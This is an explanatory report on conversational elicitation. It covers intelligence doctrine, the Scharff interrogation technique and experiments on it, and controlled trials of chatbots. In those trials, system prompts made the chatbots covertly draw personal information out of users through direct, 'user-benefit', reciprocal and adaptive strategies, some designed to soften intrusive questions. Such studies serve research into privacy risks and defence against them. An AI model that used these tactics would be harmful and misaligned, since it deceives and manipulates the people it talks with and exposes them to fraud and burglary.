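# Conversational elicitation by AI systems in social engineering and intelligence gathering

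## What conversational elicitation is

Conversational elicitation is drawing information out of a person through talk while hiding what the questioner wants to know, or why. Intelligence officers train in it, fraudsters depend on it, and most people have done it in some mild form. Chatbots can now hold the same kind of conversation, which makes elicitation a problem for computer security and AI policy. It is different from "capability elicitation", the term AI testers use for getting a model to show its full ability in a test.

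In an invented example, Marta joins an online group for people with a new dog. A member she has never met asks how anyone fits in a walk before work. Marta replies that she goes out at six, along the canal, because her shift starts at seven. The stranger sympathises, mentions a brother who works nights at a hospital, and asks whether she works at one too. She says she works at the bottling plant, where at least the shifts don't rotate. Later the stranger complains of a puppy that howls when left alone, and Marta explains how she taught her own dog to sleep until she gets home at half past three. The stranger's questions all suited the group, and in ten minutes Marta has revealed her employer, her part of town and the hours when her home is empty.

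The stranger in that exchange could be a burglar or somebody with a noisy puppy. The difference is what the stranger intends and what Marta knows about that intent, and the official definitions depend on the same two things.

### The definition

The FBI's web page *Elicitation Techniques* defines elicitation as a way to collect information that is not readily available "without raising suspicion that specific facts are being sought". The accompanying brochure (FBI, 2015) adds that the conversation can take place in person, by telephone or in writing, and that the target may never realise it had a purpose. The US Army's manual for collecting intelligence from human sources, *FM 2-22.3* (2006), describes what the target doesn't know slightly differently, saying that the source "is not aware of the specific purpose for the conversation".

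These wordings differ slightly. Marta had no idea that anyone was after facts, whereas someone who answers a bogus survey knows exactly which facts it collects and is mistaken only about their use. In this report, elicitation covers both cases.

Elicitation is also planned. The Army manual treats it as a systematic process with a specific objective and usually a specific source, for use when ordinary questioning will not work. DCSA's *Elicitation* (2021), a leaflet from the agency that protects US defence contractors against spying, likewise refers to "predetermined information". On that reading, a chatbot that stores whatever its users volunteer is not eliciting. *Power of Words* (2025), a paper on chatbots and private information, also distinguishes harvesting data in general from steering a conversation, unnoticed, toward one chosen category of sensitive information. A disclosure is any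 single item of personal information that a person gives in a conversation, and a targeted disclosure is an item of the kind the questioner wanted. The distinction affects how one reads experiments, because a chatbot could collect many disclosures but hardly any targeted ones.

Elicitation can target information that isn't secret. DCSA warns that an adversary can piece together what it wants from unclassified details collected over a long period. The SECURE Center's *What are elicitation attempts?* (2025), which advises researchers on security, lists personal information alongside trade secrets. The two parties don't have to meet, and NCIS, the US Navy's investigative service, includes the internet among the places where elicitation happens. A computer program can conduct the conversation, provided that whoever runs it has the hidden aim.

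### Four things it resembles

Elicitation is most similar to open questioning. *FM 2-22.3* uses the term debriefing for asking a cooperating person, who is usually willing and not in custody, plain questions about who, what, where and when. The manual also describes "nonpertinent" questions, which have no bearing on the collection objective and serve to conceal it or to build rapport. A debriefer can manage without these questions, but according to the manual they are essential to elicitation. Most of the talk about Marta's dog consists of them.

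Persuasion is easier to distinguish from elicitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on advanced AI, defines persuasion as influence that uses communication to change someone's beliefs. Elicitation can succeed without changing Marta's beliefs. It fits better under the report's definition of manipulation, which covers changing a person's behaviour without their full awareness, since answering a question is behaviour. Elicitation often involves deception as well, because the questioner may need a pretext, such as a false identity or a false reason for the conversation. Because persuasion and elicitation differ, an experiment in which a chatbot shifts people's political opinions is weak evidence about whether it could find out where they work.

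Attribute inference means deducing a fact about a person, such as home city or income, from text that does not state it. It does not require a conversation. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy risks from language models, describes systems that read a person's public posts and build a profile from them. In practice, inference and elicitation mix. Marta named a canal and a bottling plant, and the stranger would have to work out the rest from a map. A questioner who infers well can ask fewer questions and is less likely to arouse suspicion.

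In training data extraction, the attacker questions the model instead of using it to question people, and tries to make it reproduce passages from its training text. Du and colleagues report that researchers recovered large amounts of text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and that models can leak names, addresses and telephone numbers this way. Removing personal data from the training text helps prevent such leaks, but it doesn't stop a chatbot from asking people for the same data.

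### How a language model comes to elicit

A language model is a program that estimates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. A large language model learns to do this from an enormous amount of text. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to reduce its errors. In a chat, the model continues the conversation one word or piece of a word at a time. Fine-tuning is further training on selected data that adapts the model to a particular task or style.

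Whoever deploys a chatbot usually gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that shapes every reply and is normally hidden from the user. For example, a shoe shop might instruct its chatbot to discuss only shoes.

Developers of closed models keep the weights private and run the models on their own servers, where they can look for abuse and close customers' accounts. Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it without that supervision. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Du and colleagues point out that this weakens any safeguard built into a closed product, because an attacker can run an unrestricted model on their own computer.

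A model can be made to elicit information through instructions in its system prompt or through fine-tuning. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) compares the requirements of the two methods. Fine-tuning can require a large volume of labelled data, expensive computing and access to the model itself, while a prompt is only text, so prompting has become the usual method for malicious applications. The researchers used only prompting for their own experimental chatbots, which they tested on 502 people. Two of the three open-weight models they used took up less than 20 gigabytes each, small enough for an attacker to run without a server. The models declined when told directly to ask users for personal information, so the prompts took some work. Even so, Zhan and colleagues argue that the method requires little technical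 expertise. They note that several public platforms let anyone publish a chatbot made from a system prompt alone, including OpenAI's store, which held more than three million chatbots.

Training costs more than prompting, but it might give the model skills that nobody has to write down. A developer can fine-tune on examples of good conversations, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well without specifying how to produce them. The choice also affects detection, because a platform that hosts a chatbot can read its system prompt, but a tendency acquired in training is stored across millions or billions of weights, not as readable text.

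### Where conversation enters an attack

Social engineering means manipulating people, rather than breaking software, to obtain information, money or access. The best-known outline of such an attack comes from Kevin Mitnick, a hacker who later wrote about his methods. It has four phases: research, building rapport and trust, exploiting the trust, and using what the attacker has learned. Mouton, Malan and colleagues (2014) found this outline too loose and expanded it to six phases in *Social Engineering Attack Framework*.

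| Phase | What the attacker does | Place of conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attack formulation | Sets the goal, then picks the person who can best serve it | None |
| Information gathering | Searches websites, social networks, even rubbish bins | Possible, with the target or with others |
| Preparation | Works out a pretext and chooses a medium | None |
| Developing a relationship | Makes contact and builds rapport | Begins here |
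| Exploiting the relationship | Brings the target into a suitable mood, then elicits | Elicitation proper |
| Debriefing | Restores the target's ordinary mood, then stops or goes back for more | Keeps the target from reflecting on what happened |

Mouton and colleagues leave out Mitnick's last phase because typing in a stolen password involves no human target. In their worked example, a visitor wants to get onto a company's wireless network. The visitor learns which help-desk employee knows the password, poses as an old school acquaintance, and asks to use the network to send an email. The employee knows exactly what the visitor is asking for, but the visitor lies about who they are and why they want it.

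Elicitation can happen before the fifth phase. Du and colleagues use a shorter scheme of investigation, planning, contact and execution, and they place chatbots that coax out personal details in the first stage. Their example is a travel assistant that asks for financial details or a telephone number, supposedly to improve the itinerary. The answers can make a later attack more convincing. That attack may come from another source, so the person who gave the information may never connect it with the harmless-looking chat.

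Many attacks need no conversation. Phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages in bulk, can succeed with one message and one click. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person, and voice phishing takes place by telephone, so it does involve conversation. *The Imitation Game* (2025), a paper on crime in chat services, describes a slower pattern in which an attacker makes casual conversation first and asks for something sensitive only after establishing rapport. A filter that examines messages one at a time will find little evidence of an attack in the early messages, because they are casual conversation.

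### Why the skill is dual-use

Dual-use research or technology serves beneficial purposes and can also do harm. Elicitation is an awkward case because its beneficial and harmful uses depend on the same behaviour. A doctor taking a history needs to notice an incomplete answer and follow it up, be warm enough that the patient mentions their drinking, and remember next month what the patient said about a daughter. Research interviewers and romance fraudsters need much the same skills.

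Studies of professional interviewing support this. *Exploring the Use of Rapport in Professional Information-Gathering Contexts* (Gabbert, Hope and colleagues, 2020) reviews 35 studies in which one adult had the task of getting information from another. Twenty-eight came from criminal justice, but the paper treats intelligence debriefings, medicine and therapy as related settings. It proposes the term "professional rapport-building" for an interviewer's deliberate friendly behaviour, whether or not it leads to genuine rapport. In one script from the reviewed studies, the interviewer speaks gently, sits in a relaxed way and uses the interviewee's name. In another, the interviewer shares something personal so that the interviewee will do the same, a technique that counterintelligence agencies also warn about. *Addressing Current Issues in Assessing Professional Rapport* (Brouillard, Gabbert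 and Scott, 2024) reports wide agreement among researchers and practitioners that rapport helps people disclose, though they still disagree about what rapport is.

The doctor differs from the fraudster less in technique than in what the information is for, whether the person has agreed to give it for that use, and whether the questioner has been open about who is asking and why. These factors do not always go together. In an FBI example, someone planning a surprise party quietly finds out a friend's schedule and favourite food. The purpose is kind, but the friend has not agreed to give the information for that use. *The Imitation Game* proposes chatbots that pose as victims and draw intelligence out of criminals, using concealed questioning to protect the public.

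A questioner's technique can still give some evidence of elicitation. An honest interviewer does not need a false name, and a doctor's questions should relate to the patient's health. An observer could notice that a travel assistant asking about bank balances has strayed from its task. But a careful questioner will stay close to the declared subject, as Marta's stranger did, and then an observer can tell very little about the questioner's purpose from the transcript alone. Because elicitation uses the same skills as honest interviewing, a developer also could not train the ability out of a model without making it a worse interviewer for everyone else.

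### What automation could change

EBSCO's *Elicitation techniques*, a reference article on research methods, notes that a hundred one-hour interviews take many days, while a survey can reach a hundred people at once but can't follow up on an unexpected answer. A chatbot might be able to reach as many people as a survey and also ask follow-up questions, though experiments would have to show whether it can and how well.

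Du and colleagues argue that language models make attacks practical that once took too much labour, and open them to people without the skill. The test of that argument is uplift, meaning how much better an attacker does with a model than without one. If a model gets less out of each person than a trained human would, it is unclear whether thousands of simultaneous conversations can make up the difference. DCSA holds that elicitation takes patience and persistence, and a program does not tire, but a conversation that runs for weeks may not yield more than one that lasts ten minutes if people lose interest. A model can also write in many languages. Whether it sounds warm in all of them is an open question, as is whether it would win over people whom foreign fraudsters used to approach only in clumsy translation.

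*Power of Words* notes that users often see chatbots as a privacy risk and sometimes give them invented details. A count of disclosures may therefore include many false ones, and an attacker who wants a real address has to know which ones are false.

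## What intelligence doctrine teaches and what experiments on interviewers found

Most public advice on elicitation comes from agencies that want their own people to recognise it. The FBI, DCSA and NCIS each publish a short list of techniques for employees whom a foreign intelligence officer might approach at a conference or a party. The lists overlap, and DCSA adds a list of the human tendencies that make elicitation possible. The table pairs each main technique with the tendency it seems to rely on.

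| Technique | What the questioner does | Tendency it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Praises the person's work or asks for their opinion | Wanting to feel appreciated |
| Deliberate false statement | Gets something wrong on a subject the person knows well | Correcting others |
| Feigned ignorance | Pretends not to know the subject | Wanting to seem knowledgeable |
| Word repetition | Echoes the person's own key words | Politely carrying on when somebody seems interested |
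| Survey | Hides a few important questions among harmless ones | Wanting to help, and assuming that others are honest |
| Criticism | Runs down the person's employer or project | Defending what one cares about |
| Trading confidences | Shares something supposedly secret | Feeling obliged to return the favour |
| Shared complaint | Grumbles about work | Complaining |
| Bracketing | Offers a high and a low figure instead of asking for the number | Underestimating what information is worth |

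DCSA's leaflet explains a few of these pairings, but it prints most of the tendencies separately, so some pairings are a matter of judgement. Feigned ignorance is common in academia because lecturers are used to teaching and easily slip into it. Flattery can work without making anyone boast, since a modest engineer who credits colleagues is still talking about the project. NCIS notes that when a questioner trades confidences, the supposed secret may be untrue, and a similar exchange appears in trials of chatbots. A survey may be just an excuse to start a conversation.

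Marta's stranger used some of the milder techniques, such as the shared complaint and feigned ignorance. *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations*, a paper on training staff to notice elicitation, points out that people use many of the same techniques for ordinary professional networking. In its leaflet, NCIS asks how to tell an innocent conversation from a purposeful one and answers, "You don't know, really."

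NCIS also calls elicitation "highly effective", but neither its leaflet nor DCSA's cites evidence for the techniques or ranks them. The lists record what counterintelligence officers have seen or expect to see. They don't show how often a false statement draws a correction, or whether flattery works better than criticism.

### The direct approach

The U.S. Army's *Human Intelligence Collector Operations* (2006), discussed earlier as *FM 2-22.3*, does give success rates for the direct approach, the opposite of elicitation. According to the manual, a collector using this approach may open with administrative or nonpertinent questions but soon moves to the ones that matter, and keeps asking directly for as long as the source answers truthfully. If the source refuses, dodges or lies, the collector turns to one of 17 other approaches, such as offering an incentive or appealing to love of family.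 Almost all collection from human sources starts with direct questions, except elicitation, which is indirect by nature.

The manual says the direct approach was effective 90 percent of the time in the Second World War and 95 percent in Vietnam, Grenada, Panama and the 1991 Gulf War. If those figures are right, interrogators in those wars seldom needed anything subtler. The manual adds that, according to unofficial studies, the direct approach was "dramatically less successful" in Afghanistan and Iraq.

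There are good reasons to doubt the manual's figures for how effective the direct approach is. The 1987 edition, as quoted by the security news site OODA Loop, gave ranges of 85 to 95 percent for the Second World War and 90 to 95 percent for Vietnam, where the 2006 edition gives single numbers. The passage doesn't define "effective", and it warns that a source who answers a direct question may be lying. In *A Scientific Perspective on the 2006 U.S. Army Field Manual 2-22.3*, Brandon, Kleinman and Arthur (2020) point out that the manual gives no references for the statistics. The only field data they know of on the use of the manual's approaches come from observations of more than 950 interrogations in Iraq and Afghanistan in 2009 and 2010. Interrogators used the direct approach in over 95 percent of these, but the data don't show how well it worked. Because the manual requires interrogators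 to begin with direct questions, Brandon and colleagues suggest that using the approach so regularly may have encouraged the belief that it always works.

The manual's other techniques have little more evidence to support them. Brandon and colleagues write that nobody has ever validated the techniques, which have hardly changed in more than fifty years. In 2006, a study team from the Intelligence Science Board, an official advisory group, had also found no objective scientific basis for the techniques that US interrogators commonly used, according to FAS's *DNI Advisors Favor Non-Coercive "Intelligence Interviewing"*.

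Brandon and colleagues describe two experiments that are partial exceptions. Both tested combinations of approaches on students who believed they were involved in a real case of cheating. Evans and colleagues (2014) found that emotional approaches, whether reassuring or threatening, drew out more information than direct questions but had no effect on whether guilty students confessed. Duke and colleagues (2018) compared two sequences of approaches. Guilty students made twice as many admissions in the sequence that included "we know all", in which the interrogator pretends to have the answers already and treats the questioning as a formality. In that sequence, the interrogator also gave away three of the nine available facts and tried to convince students that resistance was futile, so it is hard to say how much "we know all" contributed.

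In one variant of this approach, the interrogator uses a padded file as a prop. The manual warns that a less naive source may reply that, if the interrogator knows everything, there is no need to talk. But it also says, more generally, that people are more willing to discuss a subject with someone who seems to know it, and that they attach less importance to a topic the questioner treats as routine. These two ideas help explain why a show of knowledge might work, and both are central to an elicitation method that psychologists have since tested at length.

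### The Scharff technique

Hanns Scharff (1907–1992) questioned more than 500 American and British fighter pilots for the German air force during the Second World War. He had no formal training as an interrogator. Prisoners described friendly conversations in which they thought they had given away very little, yet Scharff was reputed to be one of the most successful interrogators at his centre.

Researchers at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden reconstructed Scharff's method from anecdotes and Luftwaffe files. Their version starts with how prisoners protected themselves. Prisoners tried to say little, tried to work out what the interrogator wanted so they could withhold it, and saw no point in hiding what he evidently knew. *Using the Scharff-technique to elicit information* (May and Granhag, 2016) describes five tactics that draw on these habits.

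If a source means to say little, the interviewer keeps the conversation friendly, doesn't press, and asks few questions or none, so the source has little to refuse. If a source is trying to discover what the interviewer is after, the interviewer offers claims for the source to confirm or deny, and treats new information as familiar or unimportant. In the remaining tactic, the "illusion of knowing it all", the interviewer sets out what they already know and gives the source a chance to add details. This exploits the feeling that there is no harm in repeating known facts.

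Suppose the stranger in the dog group wanted to know when Marta's shift ended. Under the direct approach, the stranger would ask her. Using Scharff's tactics, the stranger might instead remark that the early shift at the plant must finish mid-afternoon, and show little interest when Marta gave the exact time.

Scharff's pretence of knowing nearly everything is almost the reverse of the feigned ignorance that the counterintelligence leaflets warn about. The two tactics may suit different targets. Someone who suspects nothing may enjoy explaining their work to a beginner, whereas a guarded source is more likely to relax about a secret that already seems to be out. The Scharff experiments mostly compared his technique with direct questioning, so they can't show whether it works better than feigned ignorance.

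The illusion also seems to work better when the interviewer doesn't claim to be well informed. In two telephone experiments by May and Granhag, each with 60 participants, some interviewers began by saying they already had most of the important information, while others simply started presenting it. Participants who heard no such claim thought the interviewer knew more, and they searched less actively for gaps in that knowledge. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that a boast would put people on alert and give them something to test. The experiments measured only what participants thought of the interviewer, because a staged interruption ended each call before they could reveal much.

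### The standard experiment

Research on the technique mostly uses variations of one design, in which volunteers play an informant who knows something about a planned terrorist attack. In May and Granhag's version, each participant had 20 minutes to memorise facts on 14 themes, such as the date of the attack, and then took a memory test. The informant sympathised with the terrorist group but needed help from the police, and so had reasons both to talk and to hold back. Researchers call such a source semi-cooperative. Participants were told to reveal neither too much nor too little. They could lie, and they didn't know how much the police contact already knew.

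An interviewer then questions the source, using either the Scharff technique or a version of the direct approach that combines open questions with specific ones. Researchers compare the results on three measures:

- New information is the number of facts the source reveals that the interviewer did not already have.
- Reading the aim is how accurately the source can tell afterwards what the interviewer wanted to find out.
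- Underestimation is the gap between how much new information the source gave and how much the source thinks they gave. A source who revealed six new facts and believes it was four has underestimated by two.

The last two measures test for concealment, which is what separates elicitation from ordinary questioning.

### What the experiments found

*Eliciting intelligence from sources*, the first test of the Scharff technique, had 93 participants. It found no difference in new information, but the technique did make the interviewer's aims harder to identify.

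Later experiments were more favourable. *Eliciting human intelligence* (Oleszkiewicz, 2016), a doctoral thesis from Gothenburg, reports three of them. In a telephone experiment with 60 people, the Scharff technique produced more new information than the direct approach. Sources underestimated how much they had revealed to a Scharff interviewer and overestimated it under direct questioning. An experiment with 200 people varied how willing the sources were to talk and how much they knew. The Scharff technique again produced more overall, and it helped most with the less cooperative sources.

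The thesis's other experiment, with 119 people face to face, compared two ways of making claims. Interviewers who offered claims that included the correct answer obtained more new information than those who mixed correct and incorrect claims or used the direct approach. The FBI and DCSA lists include the deliberate false statement, which is supposed to work because people like to correct mistakes, but in this experiment mixing in mistakes made the technique less productive. That result may not apply to an engineer chatting at a conference, because the sources in the experiment knew they were talking to an interviewer and had a reason to leave errors alone.

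Luke (2020) combined the results of existing experiments in *A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique* and concluded that the technique elicits more new information, makes the interviewer seem more knowledgeable, and leads people to underestimate how much they have revealed.

The Scharff technique does not always produce more new information than direct questioning. In *Eliciting information from small cells of sources*, Granhag, Oleszkiewicz and Kleinman (2016) divided 180 people into groups of three who shared knowledge of an attack, and interviewed each member separately. The two techniques produced equal amounts of new information, but sources underestimated their own contribution after a Scharff interview and overestimated it after direct questioning. The Scharff sources also overestimated how much the other members of their group had revealed. In a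 real cell, someone who thinks the others have already talked may have less reason to stay quiet.

Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman, in *Gathering human intelligence via repeated interviewing*, found nearly the opposite pattern. They had interviewers question 66 students three times each. The Scharff technique produced more new information, but the difference in how much students underestimated what they had revealed was not statistically significant. Perhaps people keep better track of what they have said when they know another conversation is coming. The study is small, but it is relevant here because a chatbot may talk to the same person many times.

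Experiments with professional interviewers are a harder test because professionals already have their own methods. In *Eliciting information from human sources*, Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman (2017) studied 64 Norwegian police officers who handled informants. Half were trained in the technique, and the rest used whatever approach they thought best. Police trainees played the sources. The untrained handlers asked many explicit questions and tried to motivate the source to talk, while the trained handlers mostly made claims instead of asking questions. The trained handlers came across as less eager for information and collected more of it than the untrained handlers did.

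*The Scharff technique* (Granhag, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar study of 37 military officers, with a weaker result. Each officer interviewed two university students playing sources who knew about the same attack. The untrained officers put pressure on their sources, questioned the reliability of the answers and showed disappointment, but they collected about as much new information as the trained officers. Training did make the officers seem less eager to their sources, and it led the sources to believe they had revealed less. With so few officers, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in new information.

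Getting the same amount of information while raising less suspicion still helps an intelligence gatherer, because a source who thinks the conversation was harmless is less likely to report it and more likely to talk again. None of these experiments followed sources long enough to see whether this happens.

### Sources who know the trick

The technique depends on misleading people about what the interviewer knows, so a warning might spoil it. Rantamäki, Antfolk and colleagues (2020), in *Eliciting intelligence from sources informed about counter-interrogation strategies*, tested this with 120 people. They told half the participants to think carefully about what the interviewer already knew and to offer only that. A source who manages this can appear helpful while revealing nothing new.

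The advice didn't help. Informed sources revealed an average of 1.62 pieces of information that the interviewer already had, and uninformed sources revealed 1.65. The interviewing technique made a larger difference. Sources gave 2.18 known pieces under the direct approach and 1.08 under the Scharff technique, so they were better at giving harmless facts when the interviewer asked directly. Some of that gap may come from the procedure, because a Scharff interviewer has already recited known facts and the source has less reason to repeat them.

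Informed sources who faced a Scharff interviewer tried more counter-strategies, so they had taken in the advice, but they couldn't carry it out. This isn't surprising, because the strategy depends on guessing correctly what another person knows. Rantamäki and colleagues thought that both techniques might be about equally robust against informed sources for eliciting new information. The preparation was only a short briefing on one strategy. Its failure doesn't show that people can't learn to resist, and the researchers recommend testing more thorough training.

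### How far the results carry over

All of the Scharff experiments used role-play. Researchers invented the secrets and gave them to participants shortly before the interview, so participants had no attachment to them, and nobody suffered if they said too much. Researchers try to compensate with a story that gives participants reasons both to talk and to stay quiet. In *Managing disclosure outcomes in intelligence interviews* (2024), for instance, participants imagined working in a café that overlooked a gang's territory. Talking might bring reprisals, but it might also protect a friend's young nephew. Such a story can give participants reasons to be cautious without making them afraid. The cheating experiments came closer to real stakes, and researchers ended two students' participation because of their distress. But those experiments were about admitting guilt, not about revealing information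 without realizing it.

Most participants were also students or trainees. In May and Granhag's first experiment, 42 of the 60 were studying psychology, and their average age was under 24. This could bias the results in either direction. A trained officer might notice the tactics sooner, while an ordinary person with no instructions to be careful might reveal more than the students did.

Granhag, Oleszkiewicz or both co-wrote nearly every study described here, including Rantamäki and colleagues' test of counter-strategies. Kleinman, a retired US Air Force officer, co-wrote several of the experiments and the Army manual critique that recommends the Scharff technique over "we know all". According to idw, a science press service, a US government interrogation group paid for two of the three studies in Oleszkiewicz's thesis but played no part in designing or running them. The researchers have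 published unfavourable results as well as favourable ones, which counts in their favour, but replication by a team with no stake in the technique would be stronger evidence than another study by its developers. *Eliciting intelligence using the Scharff-technique*, a student thesis by Levtova (2019), adds some evidence that the tactics work at a distance. In an online experiment with 252 people, claims concealed the interviewer's aim better than direct questions did.

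A more serious limitation for this report's purposes is that every source, unlike Marta, knew they were in an interview. The interviewer concealed which facts mattered, but not that he or she wanted information. The experiments therefore do not test the counterintelligence leaflets' central claim that flattery, criticism or feigned ignorance will get information out of people who think they are only making conversation. Luke also asks for measures that correspond more clearly to practical outcomes. Counting new facts gives a trivial detail and the location of a bomb equal value unless the researchers weight them.

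The technique also requires some prior knowledge. May and Granhag's interviewers had true information on seven of the 14 themes before the call. A questioner who knows nothing about a target can be friendly and patient, but can't convincingly pretend to know it all, and would first have to learn something from public posts, other people or earlier conversations.

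## Controlled trials of chatbots built to collect personal information

Unlike the interviewers in the Scharff experiments, the chatbots in two trials started with no information about the participants, who thought they were only trying out a chatbot. The two research teams measured different things, and the most quoted figures from each trial need careful interpretation.

### A trial with 502 people

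Zhan and colleagues presented the larger trial at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. They wrote four sets of instructions and tried each on three open-weight models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B ("7B" means 7 billion weights). They randomly assigned each participant to one of the 12 resulting chatbots, so differences between the groups should come from the chatbots rather than the participants.

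| Version | What the chatbot did | Personal items it collected | Confirmed cases of false data (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chatted normally, with no instruction to collect anything | Close to none | 3 |
| Direct | Openly asked for personal information throughout | Most, level with user-benefit | 16 |
| User-benefit | Answered the person's request, then asked | Most, level with direct | 17 |
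| Reciprocal | Answered, sympathised and shared stories as well as asking | More than benign, fewer than the other two | 4 |

Zhan and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They accepted only people with a long record of approved work and some experience of chatbots, and paid them $4 for about 20 minutes. They told participants only that the study was about their experience of talking to a chatbot. Participants could discuss anything they liked and filled in a questionnaire afterwards. The researchers excluded 98 of the 600 people who finished, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 40 to 45 people for each chatbot.

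The researchers counted disclosures with NuExtract, a language model that extracts specified kinds of information from text. They gave it 103 categories, from names to credit card numbers, and scored each conversation by the total number of items it found. One researcher also coded 60 conversations by hand, and the two sets of codes agreed well (Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

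This score treats all items alike, so a hobby counts as much as an income. Most of what participants revealed was fairly mild. They most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. Some mentioned health conditions or income, and some gave details about friends and relatives. The chatbots had no particular fact to find, so the trial measured how much people disclosed in general rather than whether a chatbot could obtain a specific piece of information.

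### More information or better information

The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most items, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal chatbots collected significantly fewer, and the benign ones collected hardly any. The researchers had predicted that the user-benefit chatbots would collect the most. They may not have clearly outperformed the direct chatbots because, in 54.1 percent of conversations with a direct chatbot, the model dealt with the person's request before asking for information, without being told to.

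The questionnaire ratings were in nearly the reverse order. Participants felt that the direct and user-benefit chatbots asked for too much, and that their questions were less relevant and less justified. They also saw more privacy risk in using these chatbots. The reciprocal chatbots scored about the same as the benign ones for trust and for how relevant and justified their requests seemed.

People also lied less to the reciprocal chatbots. The questionnaire asked participants whether they had given false data, and the researchers checked a sample of the answers against basic details that Prolific held, such as age and country. Of the 41 people they could check who admitted giving false data, 40 had done so. Of the 20 they could check who said they had been truthful, 17 had details that matched. Among the 40 people with confirmed false data, 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefit chatbot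 and four to a reciprocal one.

This check was small and covered only basic facts. Someone might lie about their age but tell the truth about an illness, or the other way round. Still, the result agrees with what participants across the whole sample reported about their own honesty.

Summaries of the trial often fail to distinguish between the amount of information collected and its quality. King's College London's press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), describes the reciprocal strategy as the most effective, as do Zhan and colleagues in the slides for their conference talk. Desmarais (2025) went further in a Euronews story, *‘Malicious’ AI chatbots want to trick people into revealing private information*, incorrectly writing that chatbots using empathy or emotional support "extracted the most information". Zhan and colleagues are more exact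 in the paper's limitations section, writing that malicious reciprocal chatbots "elicit less but more truthful data".

It is unclear which version collected the most true items, which is what an attacker would care about, because the paper shows the counts as a box plot without averages and doesn't combine them with the results on honesty. An attacker who could check answers against a leaked database might accept some lies and use the direct version. One who couldn't check them, or who wanted the person to come back, would probably do better with the reciprocal version.

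The benign chatbots are a weak comparison for judging technique. In 84.9 percent of their conversations they rarely asked for personal data, whereas the three malicious versions all asked with similar frequency. Much of the gap between benign and malicious chatbots may therefore come from whether they asked, rather than how. The direct version is a better comparison because it asked without any special technique, and neither of the other malicious versions collected more than it did. The reciprocal version's advantage was that users were more honest and less suspicious. Granhag and colleagues' study of military officers had a similar result.

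### The "12.5 times" figure

According to a King's College London press release, malicious chatbots can influence people to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information. The basis for this figure is unknown. The release doesn't give the two numbers behind the ratio or specify which chatbots were compared. The figure doesn't appear in the paper's preprint, in Zhan and colleagues' conference abstract or slides, or in *Malicious LLMs deceive people*, a summary by the researchers' own group, HASP Lab.

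Any such ratio would be unstable anyway, because the benign chatbots collected so little. In a hypothetical example, ten items is 12.5 times as many as 0.8 but only five times as many as two. The words "up to" also suggest that somebody picked the most favourable of several comparisons. The paper's own finding, that malicious chatbots collected significantly more than benign ones, is much better supported.

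### Chatbots compared with a web form

Zhan and colleagues also tested a web form, which is a simpler way to collect personal data. They recruited another 50 people and showed them an optional form before a promised chat, telling them that the details would make the chat more personal. The form had 14 basic fields (such as age, income and religion) and one open question. Only 12 people (24 percent) entered anything. Three of them completed every field, and all three gave false information.

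The researchers compared these people with participants who had talked to the two most successful chatbots, the user-benefit and reciprocal versions running on Llama 3 70B. In those groups, 39 of 40 and 40 of 43 people disclosed something personal. The claim that over 90 percent disclosed to malicious chatbots comes from these figures.

In the chats, about nine in ten people also revealed things that the form had no field for, such as family details or health problems. One participant asked for honeymoon advice and explained that the couple had met at 16 and that the participant's mother still opposed the marriage. Three people answered the form's open question, and one of them wrote only that they liked country music.

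The gap is large, but the comparison favours the chatbots. The researchers recruited the form group separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to a form or a chat, and they compared the form with their two best chatbots instead of all nine malicious ones. The form also had a button to skip it, which made refusing easy. A chatbot can ask again, and people talking about their own lives reveal things they weren't asked about.

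The paper also compares the 6 percent of people who completed the whole form with the 84 to 88 percent of questions that people answered in the chats. These are different measures, and answering most of a chatbot's questions is less demanding than filling in every field. A fairer test would randomly assign people to a form or a chatbot and seek the same facts from both groups. The chatbots might well still collect more information, but probably by a smaller margin.

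### What "reciprocal" covers

People tend to confide in those who confide in them, and this reciprocity can extend to machines. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026), a paper on giving chatbots suitable personalities, summarises experiments in which people disclosed more after a computer program had "disclosed" something about itself. The benefits depended on whether that disclosure was relevant to the conversation and seemed appropriate.

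The reciprocal chatbots in the London trial traded confidences, but they also sympathised, validated people's feelings, avoided judging them, promised confidentiality and told short stories about other people's experiences. Zhan and colleagues tested these behaviours together, so they can't tell which ones mattered. The promise of confidentiality, which has little to do with reciprocity, might have raised trust by itself.

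A minority of participants found the stories about other people artificial, but nobody complained about the supportive tone. One participant compared the experience to chatting with a friend on a messaging app, and another felt comfortable enough to say more about their worries.

A robot experiment also raises doubts about whether the stories helped. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), a robot told its human teammates about supposed past conversations with other people. They disclosed more when the robot directly prompted them to respond, but the effect didn't carry over to the rest of the interaction, and they rated this robot as a less effective teammate. The researchers suggest that people may not have regarded the stories as real self-disclosure. Working with a robot is different from a text chat, but the chatbots in the London trial used the same kind of borrowed story, so their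 success may have come mainly from being warm and undemanding. Testing each part of their approach separately would settle this.

### A chatbot that adapts to the person

The trial in *Power of Words* is closer to elicitation in the strict sense, because some of its chatbots were meant to find a specific category of information. A team at Tsinghua University in Beijing ran it in November 2024 with 84 people, mostly young and with technical backgrounds, recruited through posters in WeChat groups. The researchers divided personal information into six categories: lifestyle, socio-economic, financial, medical, tracking and authenticating (information that helps prove who someone is).

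For each reply, the adaptive version of the chatbot uses a model to estimate, from the conversation so far, how willing the person is to share and how precise their answers are. A simple rule then picks a strategy based on those estimates. Finally, a model checks whether the draft reply would seem intrusive and softens the wording.

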